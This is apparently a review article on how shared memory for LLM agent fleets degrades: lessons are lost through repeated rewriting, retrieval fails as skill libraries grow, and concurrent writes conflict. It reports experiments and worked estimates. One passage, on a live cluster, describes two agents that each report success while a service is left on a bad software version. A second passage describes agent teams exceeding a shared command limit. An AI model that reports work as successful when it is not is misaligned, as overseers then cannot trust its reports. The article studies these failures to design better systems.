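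The table doesn't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' view that editing old lessons is the most damaging single step. Forbidding edits added only 7 points, about as much as results varied between runs, while hiding the old lessons from the model added another 20. Hiding them isn't practical, however, because the model then can't avoid writing duplicates. With eight puzzles per update, the hidden store grew to nearly five times as many entries as the visible one and eventually overflowed the context window.

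The study's first author, Dylan Zhang, describes repeated rewriting as a loop with nothing to anchor it. In each update, the model writes text that is plausible given the previous version, and the next update treats that text as a record of what happened. Unusual details are the most likely to drop out. For example, GPT-5-mini rewrote its notes on the puzzle "recolor the largest object" 50 times. The first version gave "max size" as an example of what to measure. The last mentioned only "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell what to look for.

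Updating less often reduced the loss. GPT-5.4's final accuracy was 59% when it received 32 puzzles per update and 43% when it received one. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by only 2 points for GPT-5.5 and 4 for GPT-5.4, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause. The tasks didn't change, so this decline differs from the forgetting that new training can cause in a model's weights.

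An automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss, raising accuracy with one damaged store from 48% to 66%. The agent improved mainly by relying less on its memory, since the best instructions told it to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to ignore the strategy if it conflicted with the examples.

### Stronger models in charge of their own notes

A capable agent with full control of its notes might avoid these problems. Zhang and colleagues gave four models that control in OpenCode, a program for running coding agents, and set each model's reasoning budget to its maximum. The agents could freely inspect, revise and delete entries over 400 steps. The table shows the share of 50 test puzzles they solved.

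| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% (step 32) | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% (step 64) | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% (step 64) | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% (step 128) | 18% |

All four did best early and then declined. Some of that decline is probably not real, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. With 50 puzzles, chance alone can easily move a score by six or seven points. At its best, GPT-5.5 solved only one more puzzle than it did without memory.

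Comparing the first column with the last avoids this problem. After 400 steps of experience, Sonnet 5 kept a gain of 8 points, GLM 5.2 ended where it began, and the other two finished 10 points lower. Sonnet 5, the only model to improve, was not the strongest solver.

Better models may still lose less. The researchers also ran seven published memory methods with two models and measured how far each fell from its best result. The average fall on AppWorld was 20 points with GPT-5.4-mini and 11 with Sonnet 5, and on WebShop it was 13 with GPT-5.4-mini and 3 with Sonnet 5. If that trend continues, the harm from rewriting could become small for routine work, but not disappear.

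The OpenCode test doesn't settle whether it will. It covers one kind of puzzle, and the researchers report no repeated runs of the test. They also don't compare these agents with the same four models reading untouched solutions, so we can't tell how much of the final shortfall came from rewriting. An agent trained to maintain notes, or told to keep the original solution beside each lesson, might do better.

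### Keeping records and editing item by item

The simplest alternative to rewriting is to keep the records unchanged. In the 400-update experiment, the unedited solutions raised the score by 38 points over no memory. The next table compares records of past runs with three methods that write lessons from them. ACE, described below, edits its lessons item by item, while Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites one document after every task. The ALFWorld figures are averages of four runs.

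| Test and model | No memory | Records | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 73% | 65% | 68% | 68% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5-mini | 14% | 23% | 13% | 19% | 8% |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 59% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 66% | 74% | 68% | 64% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 91% | 75% | 69% | 57% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 51% | 82% | 60% | 46% | 48% |

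Records did best in five of the six rows. A model had made these records by summarizing each run once, because the full transcripts were too long to fit in the prompt together. The table therefore supports summarizing each run separately and not rewriting the summary afterward, but it doesn't show that agents need the full transcripts.

Letting the model choose between keeping records and rewriting them gave mixed results. GPT-5.4 mostly kept whole records. Reading only those records worked about as well as also reading the lessons it wrote, while reading only the lessons was no better than having no memory. In ten repeated runs, having this choice raised final accuracy from 43% to 49% when puzzles arrived one at a time, but lowered it from 48% to 40% when they arrived in groups of eight.

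Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), a separate team, introduced ACE in *Agentic Context Engineering* after noticing a sudden form of the same damage. On AppWorld, Dynamic Cheatsheet shrank its notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single update, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. They called this context collapse. It also happened in one of the later ALFWorld runs, when GPT-5-nano merged 50 entries into one and the three agents reading them each lost 6 to 13 of their 35 to 37 successes.

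ACE prevents a model from replacing the whole store at once. It keeps lessons as numbered items, each with a count of how often agents found it helpful or harmful. After a run, one model call looks for lessons and another turns them into a few new items. Ordinary software then adds these to the store and removes near-duplicates, leaving the other items unchanged.

Many small updates can leave an agent much better off. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported that ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld's test tasks from 42.4% to 59.4% after up to five passes through the training tasks. Jayaram and colleagues ran ACE themselves with a newer DeepSeek model and found a gain of 8.4 points.

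ACE did less well in the later comparison. It kept a clear advantage over no memory in ALFWorld, but on AppWorld it helped only one of the four models. When ACE was given the correct answers while writing its lessons, Qwen3.5-27B rose to 76%, above its score with records, but the other three models still scored lower than they did with records. ACE also fell furthest from its best result of the seven methods, dropping 50 points on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini, but only 10 with Sonnet 5.

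Editing item by item protects old lessons from careless rewriting, but it doesn't ensure that new lessons are correct. The ACE paper acknowledges that the method depends on reliable feedback and a model that can find useful lessons. In the paper's test of labeling financial documents, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to learn during the test without the correct answers.

The strongest evidence in favor of consolidation comes from Jayaram and colleagues, who merged their 290 AppWorld lessons in two ways. When they asked for a small set of highly relevant rules, they got 12 that read well and raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate by 2.9 points. This list left out advice that mattered in only a few situations. Merging only the lessons that gave equivalent advice left 191, which raised the success rate by 9.5 points, from 79.8% to 89.3%. Of the 191, 144 came from a single lesson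 each, so most of the resulting lessons had not been merged.

These researchers consolidated once, from a fixed set of runs whose outcomes they knew. Their result fits the finding that a single consolidation does less harm than a long series, but they didn't test what would happen to the 191 guidelines after hundreds more updates. Careful merging also didn't remove errors. One widely supported guideline was to stop reading a list when a page held fewer items than the limit. One agent assumed the limit was 20, but the app returned 5 items at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page. Several runs had produced the guideline, but none had tested that assumption.

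Many of these problems would be easier to repair if each merged lesson still pointed to its sources, as the lessons in WikiTrace do. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) accepts that repeated rewriting first helps and then harms, and recommends keeping such links. *MEMOIR* (2026) keeps them by recording the identifiers of all the evidence behind a merged entry, and it applies a merge only if the result passes two quality checks and is short enough. The links are easy to lose, and an early version of Jayaram's software silently dropped information about where merged guidelines came from.

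### When many agents feed one store

In most of these experiments, one model updated the store in order from a single stream of tasks. At the online shop, thirty instances that together finish 300 tasks a day would reach 400 single-task updates in less than two days. They would probably also handle a wider mix of tasks, which would give the model more chances to merge unlike cases.

Updating the store once after many runs is an obvious remedy, since larger batches helped GPT-5.4 with its puzzles, but Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Combee* that it works only up to a point. They used ACE with different numbers of runs per update and tested the resulting lessons on AppWorld, averaging two measures of success for each score.

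| Runs combined per update | Score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 53.3 |
| 1 | 58.1 |
| 5 | 63.7 |
| 10 | 65.4 |
| 20 | 58.1 |
| 40 | 55.7 |
| 40, merged in stages | 65.8 |

With 40 runs at once, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The loss was clearer in a test of financial calculations, where going from one run per update to 100 reduced the store from 264 lessons to 21 and accuracy from 87.0% to 72.5%. Agents had marked 19 lessons as helpful at least three times with single-run updates, but none with 100 runs per update. All the material fitted in the context window, but the model kept general reminders and left out specifics such as rounding rules.

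Merging in stages gives each model call less to summarize. Li and colleagues divide n runs into about √n groups, so 40 runs make six or seven groups of about six. A model merges the lessons within each group, then merges the results in a second round. Each lesson also enters the process twice, grouped with different lessons each time, so one poor merge is less likely to lose it. The staged method took 7 minutes to build its store, compared with 86 minutes for updating after every run.

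Merging in stages also limits how many times a lesson is rewritten. A detail with a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite has a 96% chance of surviving a two-stage merge, but about a 13% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites in a row. If the shop merged its agents' lessons once a day, the number of rewrites would depend on how many days had passed, regardless of how many agents it used.

That still leaves 400 rewrites after 400 days if every merge reworks the existing store. Li and colleagues trained on 90 AppWorld tasks, so with 40 runs per update, a full pass took only three updates. The agents in the OpenCode test performed best after 32 to 128 steps and then declined, so a three-update test is too short to show whether staged merging would prevent the same decline.

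## Whether retrieval fails as the store grows

Agents that keep every record unedited avoid the damage that rewriting causes, but their store grows with every task. At 300 tasks a day, the online shop's thirty agents would add 10,000 records in about five weeks. A record then helps only if the system can retrieve it for the agent that needs it.

### How a search chooses what to show

A similarity search usually compares the task's list of numbers, or vector, with each entry's by the cosine of the angle between them:

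similarity(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

Here q is the task's vector and e is the entry's. The score is close to 1 when the software treats the two texts as nearly the same in meaning. The search ranks all the entries by this score and shows the agent only the top k. If k is five, the agent doesn't see the entry in sixth place for that task.

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that an entry is useful. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity scores with a language model's rating of whether two skills do the same job. Reading a JSON file and reading a JSONL file scored 0.93 for similarity, but the model rated them 0.30 for doing the same job, because the two formats need different handling. "Cross-document reconciliation" and "multi-document evidence synthesis" scored only 0.59 for similarity, though the model rated them 0.95. A search can therefore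 rank a similarly worded entry above the right one, or miss the right one because its author used different words.

### More useful entries and more competitors

A larger store is more likely to contain an entry that helps with the task, but it also contains more distractors that can push that entry out of the top five.

A simple calculation, not taken from any study, shows how the two combine. Suppose each other entry has a probability of 0.001 of outscoring the right one, independently of the rest. The right entry reaches the top five if at most four of the N others beat it, which has the probability

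Σ (from j = 0 to 4) C(N, j) × 0.001ʲ × 0.999ᴺ⁻ʲ

Suppose also that one entry in 2,000 would help with the task, and that all the helpful entries contain much the same information and so get the same score.

| Entries | Store holds a helpful one | It reaches the top five | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 99.6% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 78% | 82% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 3% | 3% |

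The store becomes more useful as it grows to a few thousand entries, then becomes almost useless, with performance falling to 3%, even though every entry is correct and current. Showing ten entries instead of five raises performance to 46%, but doubling the store again lowers it to below 1%.

Entries in real stores don't compete independently, so real stores don't behave like this. When an agent searches for the test command, a note about refunds will almost never outscore the right note, however many notes about refunds there are, but another note about testing often might. Retrieval therefore depends on the number of entries similar to the right one, which can stay small in a store that covers many subjects.

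Near-duplicate notes make retrieval failures more likely. Suppose six of the shop's agents each record that "make test" needs a local database. If one of these notes outscores the note an agent needs about "make test-all", the others probably do too, and copies of one fact fill all five places. A lone agent might remember that it had already written the note, but thirty agents working at once can't know what the others are about to write.

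Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, measured the dilution with real skills. They took tasks that came with the right skills and added irrelevant ones from a public marketplace. A similarity search put 90% of the right skills in its top five when there were 100 irrelevant ones, 74% when there were 1,000, and 62% when there were 10,000. If every irrelevant skill had the same independent chance of displacing the right one, a search that found 74% at 1,000 would find almost none at 10,000.

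We would expect a slower fall if some tasks have many rivals and others have few. Suppose each other entry has a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring the right one for a quarter of tasks, and a 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 chance for the other three quarters respectively. The right entry then reaches the top five for nearly all tasks among 100 others, for 76% among 1,000, 51% among 10,000 and 26% among 100,000. Each tenfold growth lowers the share by about 25 percentage points. *The Scaling Laws of Skills in LLM Agent Systems* found this logarithmic pattern when 15 language models chose from up to 1,141 real skills. In smaller libraries, the models confused similar skills. In larger ones, they also chose unrelated skills, or "black-hole skills" with descriptions so general that they seemed to suit everything.

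### Agents that open nothing

Agents often browse a skill library instead of searching it, and see only names and short descriptions until they open a skill. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested how well this works on 82 tasks with three open models, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. They also had the models choose skills from the same lists without doing the tasks. The last column is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

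| Irrelevant skills added | Right skills opened during the task | Right skills chosen when only choosing | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 98.4% | 51.6% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 88.7% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 73.9% | 38.6% |
| No skills at all | – | – | 29.2% |

With 1,000 irrelevant skills on the list, agents opened no skill in 52% of runs, up from 9% with no irrelevant skills. They seldom opened the wrong one. The models could still recognise most of the right skills when choosing a skill was their only task, so the failure came largely from having to choose while working.

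The library still helped at that size, but its advantage over having no skills shrank from 22 points to 9, averaged over the three models, and almost disappeared for MiniMax M2.5. This loss is serious, though it does not show that a growing store eventually does more harm than good. Success rates can also hide retrieval failures, because a capable model can often solve a task without the skill it overlooked. In a smaller test, adding 1,000 irrelevant skills cut the share of right skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened from 81% to 31%, but its success rate fell only from 65% to 62%.

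The text of the irrelevant skills' entries did more harm than the length of the list. On ten of the tasks, the researchers replaced those skills' names, descriptions and locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. Agents then opened 64% of the right skills, up from 19% and close to the 74% they opened without any irrelevant skills. Replacing only the descriptions worked almost as well. Telling agents to plan which skills to use before starting raised the share only to 45%. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills, but it opened only one of them and failed. The researchers suggest that each description acts as a small instruction to keep in mind ("open this when you meet a spreadsheet"), and that a thousand of these compete with the task.

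Small libraries have the same problem. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, placed one relevant skill in libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Agents chose it less often with 10 skills than with 1, but little changed between 10 and 30. As before, the agent called no skill in most failed runs. The plateau is consistent with the results for larger libraries, since the test stopped at 30 skills, drawn from a varied collection of 79 across nine fields.

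The software around the model also affects whether it uses stored skills. In the main test by Han and colleagues, GLM-5.1 opened the relevant skill in 32% of runs in Claude Code but 71% in OpenAI's Codex. Part of the failure to use stored experience may therefore be easy to fix.

Pushing agents to open more skills is a risky fix, though. Han and colleagues compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the relevant skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any library. Agents that followed the skill's instructions closely did better than those without a library, but agents that followed them only partly did worse. The models that used relevant skills best were also often the worst at ignoring skills that shared only a topic with the task. In another test, reported by The Decoder, Kimi had a loading rate of 86% when only relevant skills were available, while Claude opened all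 of them in 49% of runs, or 31% once the researchers added distractors. Yet Kimi's frequent loading did not make it better at the tasks.

### Similar skills or too many skills

Xiaoxiao Li (2026) reports the steepest fall in accuracy, in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to pick the right skill from artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills. They were right more than 95% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. Li describes this as a capacity limit, like that of human working memory, which both models reached between 50 and 100 skills.

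The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Yubo Li, 2026) attributes a gentler decline to the same paper, with accuracies of 96–98% at 16 to 32 skills, 92% at 64, 78% at 128 and 64% at 256. These figures are a poor guide to the experiment's results, because the original sweep used different library sizes and found a much deeper fall.

Even the original result may reflect how similar the skills were more than how many there were. The 200 skills came from 40 categories with five skills each. A model that always found the right category and then guessed among its five skills would score 20% on average. In smaller random samples, most skills have fewer others from the same category to be confused with.

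Xiaoxiao Li's other experiments support the same conclusion. With 20 clearly different skills, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes. When the 20 consisted of ten pairs of look-alikes, such as adding numbers and averaging them, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. With ten skills that each had two look-alikes, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. Both models are old, and newer ones should have a higher limit, but the results give no reason to think they would have no limit.

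Some of the similar entries in a skill library come from how the model writing it records experience. Guan and colleagues had agents work through 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law and finance, and add to a skill library after each task. GPT-4o tended to write a new skill for each task, while GPT-5.3-Codex merged related experience into one procedure. GPT-4o wrote 384 skills and seldom reused them, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 205 and used them more often. A model graded the skills, and the average was 5.7 for GPT-4o's and 7.9 for GPT-5.3-Codex's.

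The models also differed in how well they wrote skills and recognised chances to use them, so this contrast doesn't show that library size reduced reuse. GPT-4o still improved with its large library. Its average score was 0.077 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when it started each task afresh, not far below GPT-5.3-Codex's gain of 0.098.

Much of that improvement may have had little to do with skills. In three of the fields, the researchers also tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 without skills but with their earlier work and feedback kept in context. The models averaged 0.585 this way, against 0.582 with a skill library and 0.469 when they started afresh. Over 100 tasks, at least, keeping the history worked as well as organising it into skills. But a fleet that completes 100 tasks in a morning would soon have too much history to keep in context.

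### Better ways of choosing

The simplest remedy, tested in the experiment with irrelevant skills, is to have one model call choose up to five skills and show the working agent only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of tasks solved from 38.6% to 51.6%, the same as with no irrelevant skills. It also cut the text processed per run from about 2 million tokens to 550,000, because the agent no longer read the whole list at every step.

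A list of 10,000 skills is too long for one model call, so Liu, Chen and Zhang had a model write several queries for different parts of the task, ran a similarity search for each, and had the model choose from the combined results. Agents solved 50.4% of tasks this way, compared with 52.9% when the same method ran without irrelevant skills. A plain search with one query reached only 41.5% at 10,000 skills. The better method therefore nearly eliminated the decline over this range of sizes. But agents still opened only 55% of the right skills, and a selection made at the start can leave out a skill the agent later discovers it needs.

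In hierarchical routing, the agent first picks a category, such as payments or testing, and then an entry within it. In Xiaoxiao Li's tests with 60 to 120 skills, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 45% to between 83% and 85%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The categories fitted the test unusually well, because each group held three near-synonyms and every task belonged to one group. At the shop, a note about testing the payment code could be filed under either category, and an agent that opens the wrong one won't see it. Each stage also adds a chance of error, so an agent that is right 95% of the time at each of three levels reaches the right entry only 86% of the time.

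Categories don't help when a task needs several skills that look unrelated. To count the pedestrians in a video, for instance, an agent may also need a skill for extracting still frames, which the request never mentions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, address this by linking skills in advance when one produces what another takes as input. A search by meaning and keywords finds a few starting skills, and their scores then spread along the links in repeated rounds:

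s ← αp + (1 − α)Tᵀs

Here s contains every skill's current score, p contains the starting scores, T sets how much of its score each skill passes along each link, and α sets how strongly every round pulls the scores back towards the starting skills. The method gives most weight to links followed backwards, from a skill to whatever it depends on.

With a library of 1,000 skills, GPT-5.2 Codex earned an average reward of 34.4 out of 100 using this method, 7.0 points more than with access to the whole library, and used 56.7% fewer tokens. With a plain similarity search, it earned only 21.5. Spreading scores forwards instead of backwards lowered the reward by 9.1 points, more than removing the links altogether did, which suggests that the benefit came from finding prerequisites. The advantage appeared only once the library had passed a few hundred skills. Each result is an average of just two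 runs, but the method also came first with two other models and in household tasks.

The two studies had opposite results for plain similarity search. In *Graph-of-Skills* it did worse than giving agents the whole library, while Liu, Chen and Zhang found it did better at 1,000 skills (46.5% of tasks solved against 38.6%). The studies used different models and presented the skills differently, so neither ranking is safe to generalise.

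The graph method is also harder to apply to notes. Skills have inputs and outputs that software can match, but a fact about the shop's payment limit has neither. A person or a model would have to record which procedures depend on that fact, much as CUPMem needs a list of the areas of life that a change might affect.

Yubo Li's survey describes tests of the largest stores, which held 26,000, 34,000 and 80,000 skills. With 80,000, a search that used only names and descriptions missed details that distinguish one skill from another, so the system had to compare full texts and then rank the candidates again. With 26,000, better search helped, but agents loaded skills at similar rates whether or not the right one was available, and whether or not they needed it. The tests show that a system can search stores of this size, but even when it finds the right skill, the agent must still decide whether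 to use it. They don't track how results change as a single store grows.

### When the curve falls, flattens or rises

Most of these experiments put the right skill in the library from the start and then add useless ones, so growth can only harm results or leave them unchanged. With a good selection step, results barely change. In a working store, new entries may also cover tasks that the old ones didn't, and results can then improve as the store grows, as they did in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*.

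Which effect is stronger depends on what the agents write about. If the shop's fleet takes on new kinds of work, its new notes mostly cover new subjects and rarely compete with old ones. If it keeps doing the same work, most new notes resemble existing ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally common problems, agents that write one note per encounter have about ten notes on each problem after 100,000 encounters. At least 90,000 of those notes repeat a problem the store already covered, so they compete with existing notes in search while adding almost no new knowledge. Removing repeats would slow the growth of competing notes without losing knowledge, provided that the upkeep keeps the few repeats that contain a new condition or correction.

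Researchers could separate these effects by building stores of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 entries from the records of a large fleet of agents working on real projects. In one series, the store would grow as it did when the agents wrote it. In another, every store would contain the same entries that help with the test tasks, and only the number of other entries would grow. Agents would attempt each task without a store, with ordinary retrieval, and with the helpful entries chosen by people who know the projects. The researchers would also log whether the search returned a helpful entry and whether the agent opened it.

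In the naturally growing series, results with hand-picked entries would show how useful the stored experience is. If those results kept rising while results with ordinary retrieval levelled off, the store would hold useful knowledge that the agents couldn't find, and better search would be worth the money. If both levelled off together, the agents would be running out of useful things to write down, and better search wouldn't help.

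## Conflicts when many agents write at once

As a fleet grows, it fills the store faster, and more agents write to the store at the same time. Their changes can erase or contradict each other, even if every agent is careful and every finding is correct.

### How one save erases another

Suppose the online shop keeps a single note about its payment company. Version 7 has one line, "Requests time out after 30 seconds." Two agents then each learn something new.

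| Time | Event | Note in the store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent A reads version 7 | Version 7: time-out |
| 10:01 | Agent B reads version 7 | Version 7: time-out |
| 10:04 | A adds that refunds need a separate key, and saves the whole note | Version 8: time-out, refunds |
| 10:06 | B adds that the test card expires in October, and saves the whole note | Version 9: time-out, test card |

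B's copy never contained the line about refunds, so B's save deletes it. This is called a lost update. Neither agent gets an error message, and A has no reason to look at the note again.

A version check prevents this. With each save, an agent has to state which version it started from. At 10:06 B tries to save an edit based on version 7, but the store rejects it because the current version is 8. B reads version 8, adds the line about the test card, and saves version 9 with all three lines. The store has to compare the versions and write the note in one indivisible step. Otherwise two saves could both pass the check before either took effect. Database engineers call this optimistic concurrency control, since agents work without waiting for each other and the store checks for conflicts only when they save.

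In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) tested a version check of this kind in software that sits between agents and their shared entries. Without the check, the last write wins, and when four agents wrote to one entry, all 20 trials ended with silent overwrites. In a larger test, four agents each tried to save ten changes to one entry. All 40 changes were saved with the check, but only 10 without it. Khan points out that the design of the test fixes these numbers, because one of four simultaneous saves survives each round. The results confirm that the software works, but they don't measure how often real agents collide.

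Preventing lost updates is a solved engineering problem. Khan built S-Bus and ran the same workload on it and on PostgreSQL and Redis, two widely used data stores with their own conflict checks. In a test, the three systems together rejected 427,308 conflicting saves and let none through. Khan therefore presents S-Bus as more convenient for agents than a database, but no safer.

The check makes some agents repeat work. When 16 agents kept saving to the same entry, S-Bus rejected 85.6% of their attempts. If each attempt independently has that same chance of rejection, an agent has a 54% chance of saving a change within five tries and needs about 19 tries for a 95% chance. A database program can retry in milliseconds, but an agent may have to reread the entry and rewrite its contribution each time.

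### How often writers collide

A rough estimate, not taken from any study, shows how collisions grow with the fleet. Suppose n agents each rewrite one of m entries in the same interval, choosing at random. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents, and each pair has a 1 in m chance of choosing the same entry, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2m

| Agents | Entries | Colliding pairs | Saves lost without a version check |
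|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 368 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 48 |

If the store stays the same size, ten times as many agents produce about a hundred times as many colliding pairs. The number of lost saves is smaller than the number of colliding pairs, because three agents writing to the same entry make three pairs but lose only two saves. Collisions happen when agents overlap in the time between reading an entry and saving it. An agent that spends several minutes reasoning between those steps takes far longer than an ordinary program, so many more agents overlap with it.

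Agents choose some entries more often than others, which makes collisions much more common. If half of 100 agents each rewrite one of the ten most popular entries and the rest spread out over the other 990, about 124 pairs collide, compared with about 5 if all the agents choose at random. At the shop, the popular entries would probably be the index and the notes on testing.

Partitioning, which gives every agent its own entries to write, removes these collisions completely. Dividing the fleet into teams does much less. If g equal teams each get an equal share of the entries, the expected number of colliding pairs is

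n(n − g) / 2m

With 1,000 agents and 1,000 entries, splitting into ten teams reduces the number of colliding pairs only from about 500 to 495, because each team has fewer agents but also fewer entries. Even 500 teams of two leave 250 colliding pairs. Khan designed S-Bus mainly for full partitioning, where each agent writes only its own entry but can read everyone else's.

### Why separate entries are not enough

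Agents can interfere with each other even when they never write to the same place. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a live cluster, a group of computers that runs a company's services. A faulty update had left three services on a bad version of their software. One agent listed the affected services and repaired them. Before the repair, a second agent had copied the version number of one of these services to set up a trial copy, which would take a small share of customer traffic at the next release. It created the trial copy after the first agent had made its list, so the repair missed it. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version.

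If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the trial copy would have ended up with the good version. Databases can prevent such accidents with a guarantee called serializability. Programs that run at the same time then produce the same result as if they had taken turns in some order, though which order isn't guaranteed.

A consistency model specifies when one writer's changes become visible to others and in what order. Under a strict model, all readers see the same changes in the same order, while under a weaker one, a reader may get an old version for a while after another agent has replaced it. Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, point out that hardware designers have precise consistency models, but nobody had formally defined one for memories that many agents share. They add that such a memory needs rules for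 what a reader should do when entries conflict.

To catch accidents like the one with the trial copy, a store has to check what an agent read as well as what it writes. S-Bus does this by logging every entry an agent fetches and rejecting a save if any of them has changed since. Khan tested it on four agents that each planned one part of a data system and read the other three parts. Without the check, 590 of 639 saves relied on an entry that had since changed, compared with none of 638 with it. It is less clear whether the check improves the work. In another test with separate entries, a language model judged all 300 results coherent with the check and all 300 without it.

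These guarantees take more time and computation with agents, because agents read widely and work slowly. Lyu and colleagues took ten tasks from existing benchmarks, gave each a second task designed to interfere with it, and ran each pair ten times under each method. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended in a state that taking turns could have produced. Locks, which make agents wait for anything another agent is using, fixed most of this but were only 4% faster than taking turns. They also led to 0.81 deadlocks (cases where each agent waits for the other) per run. Checking for conflicts and restarting the losing agent was 7% slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens.

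CoAgent, the researchers' own system, lets the model decide which overlaps matter. It gives the agents an order at the start but lets them work at the same time. If an agent changes something that a later one in the order has already read, CoAgent notifies the later agent. That agent's model judges whether the change affects its plan, and the agent redoes only the affected steps. With the trial copy, the second agent was notified that the version had changed, corrected that one field, and kept the rest of its work. CoAgent can also undo changes made in the wrong order, and it delays irreversible actions, such as payments, until all earlier agents have finished.

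This made the runs 1.4 times as fast as having the agents take turns, but lowered correctness by about 5%. The entire drop came from five runs in which the model misjudged whether a notification mattered. That is a good result for a small, cheap model, but each test had only two agents, and every tool had to declare in advance what it reads and writes. With a thousand agents, each might receive many more notifications, and nobody has shown that the drop would stay near 5%.

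### Conflicts that pass every check

Suppose one of the shop's agents finds that the network sometimes drops requests and adds "retry failed calls" to the entry on network errors. Another finds that a customer paid twice and adds "never retry payments" to the entry on the payment company. Each agent edits the current version of its entry, so both saves pass the version check. Neither agent read the other's entry, so S-Bus detects no changed read and CoAgent notifies no one. But the two instructions are in semantic conflict when a payment call fails. An agent that retrieves both entries may work out that payments are an exception, but one that retrieves only the entry on network errors may charge a customer twice.

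Serializability doesn't help either. The store would contain the same two instructions if the second agent had started an hour after the first one finished and hadn't opened the entry on network errors. Serializability prevents only the errors that arise when programs' steps mix, and it assumes that each program is correct when it runs alone. A database can enforce a rule that someone has written into it, such as that a balance must never fall below zero, but it stores these two instructions as text and has no rule that they are incompatible.

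*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) shows that, in its tests, agents kept to a rule much better when software could check and enforce it. Teams of three agents shared a limit of 20 commands, and without enforcement they exceeded it in all five runs. When they were shown the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four runs. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stayed within the limit.

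Notes can conflict as a group even when every pair is compatible. Suppose the shop's store has notes that a release must finish by 6 a.m., that it must wait for the backup that starts at 4 a.m., and that the backup takes three hours. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A store of 4,000 notes has about 8 million pairs and 10.7 billion groups of three, so checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Heng had agents match terms across several vocabularies, with each agent seeing only part of the whole. The agents left hidden clashes in 9 of 40 tasks. Comparing the results in pairs found none of them. A check across the whole network removed them all but somewhat reduced the quality of the repaired matches. That check relied on a precise rule about which terms had to stay distinct, and most notes have no such rule.

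Preventing lost updates can leave more contradictions in the store. Khan had four agents write to one shared entry on subjects such as how to divide an investment portfolio. A language model found contradictions in all 90 final versions with the version check and in 77 of 90 without it. The check preserved more of the agents' incompatible proposals, such as holding 65% in shares and holding 60%. Losing three of every four proposals is not a solution, but if all of them are kept, someone still has to choose among them.

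Automatic merging works when agents only add separate facts, like the two lines about the payment company. It can't combine "use PostgreSQL" with "use DynamoDB", because the project needs one database. Khan asked GPT-4o-mini to merge each of 45 conflicting pairs of changes twice, and in two thirds of cases the two merged texts shared less than 60% of their words. This variation makes the merges hard to reproduce or audit, but it doesn't show that they were wrong, because different wording can have the same meaning.

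### Fixed rules and automatic detection

The fixed procedure in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, called the Conflict Resolution Tracer, chooses between claims without using a model. It gives each claim a score:

score = (recency + evidence + trust) / 3

The three components of a claim's score (recency, evidence and trust) each run from 0 to 1. Recency halves every 24 hours by default. Evidence ranges from 1.00 for confirmed user input to 0.30 for an agent's bare assertion, with a tool's output at 0.85. Trust is the agent's past accuracy on the subject and starts at 0.5. If two conflicting claims' scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both, with the older one active and the newer one pending.

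Suppose two agents record different limits for the payment company at about the same time, one from a tool's output and the other from a guess. If the agents are equally trusted, the two entries' scores differ by 0.18, so the store keeps the tool's figure. If both agents were guessing and wrote an hour apart, the scores would differ by about 0.01, and the store would keep both entries.

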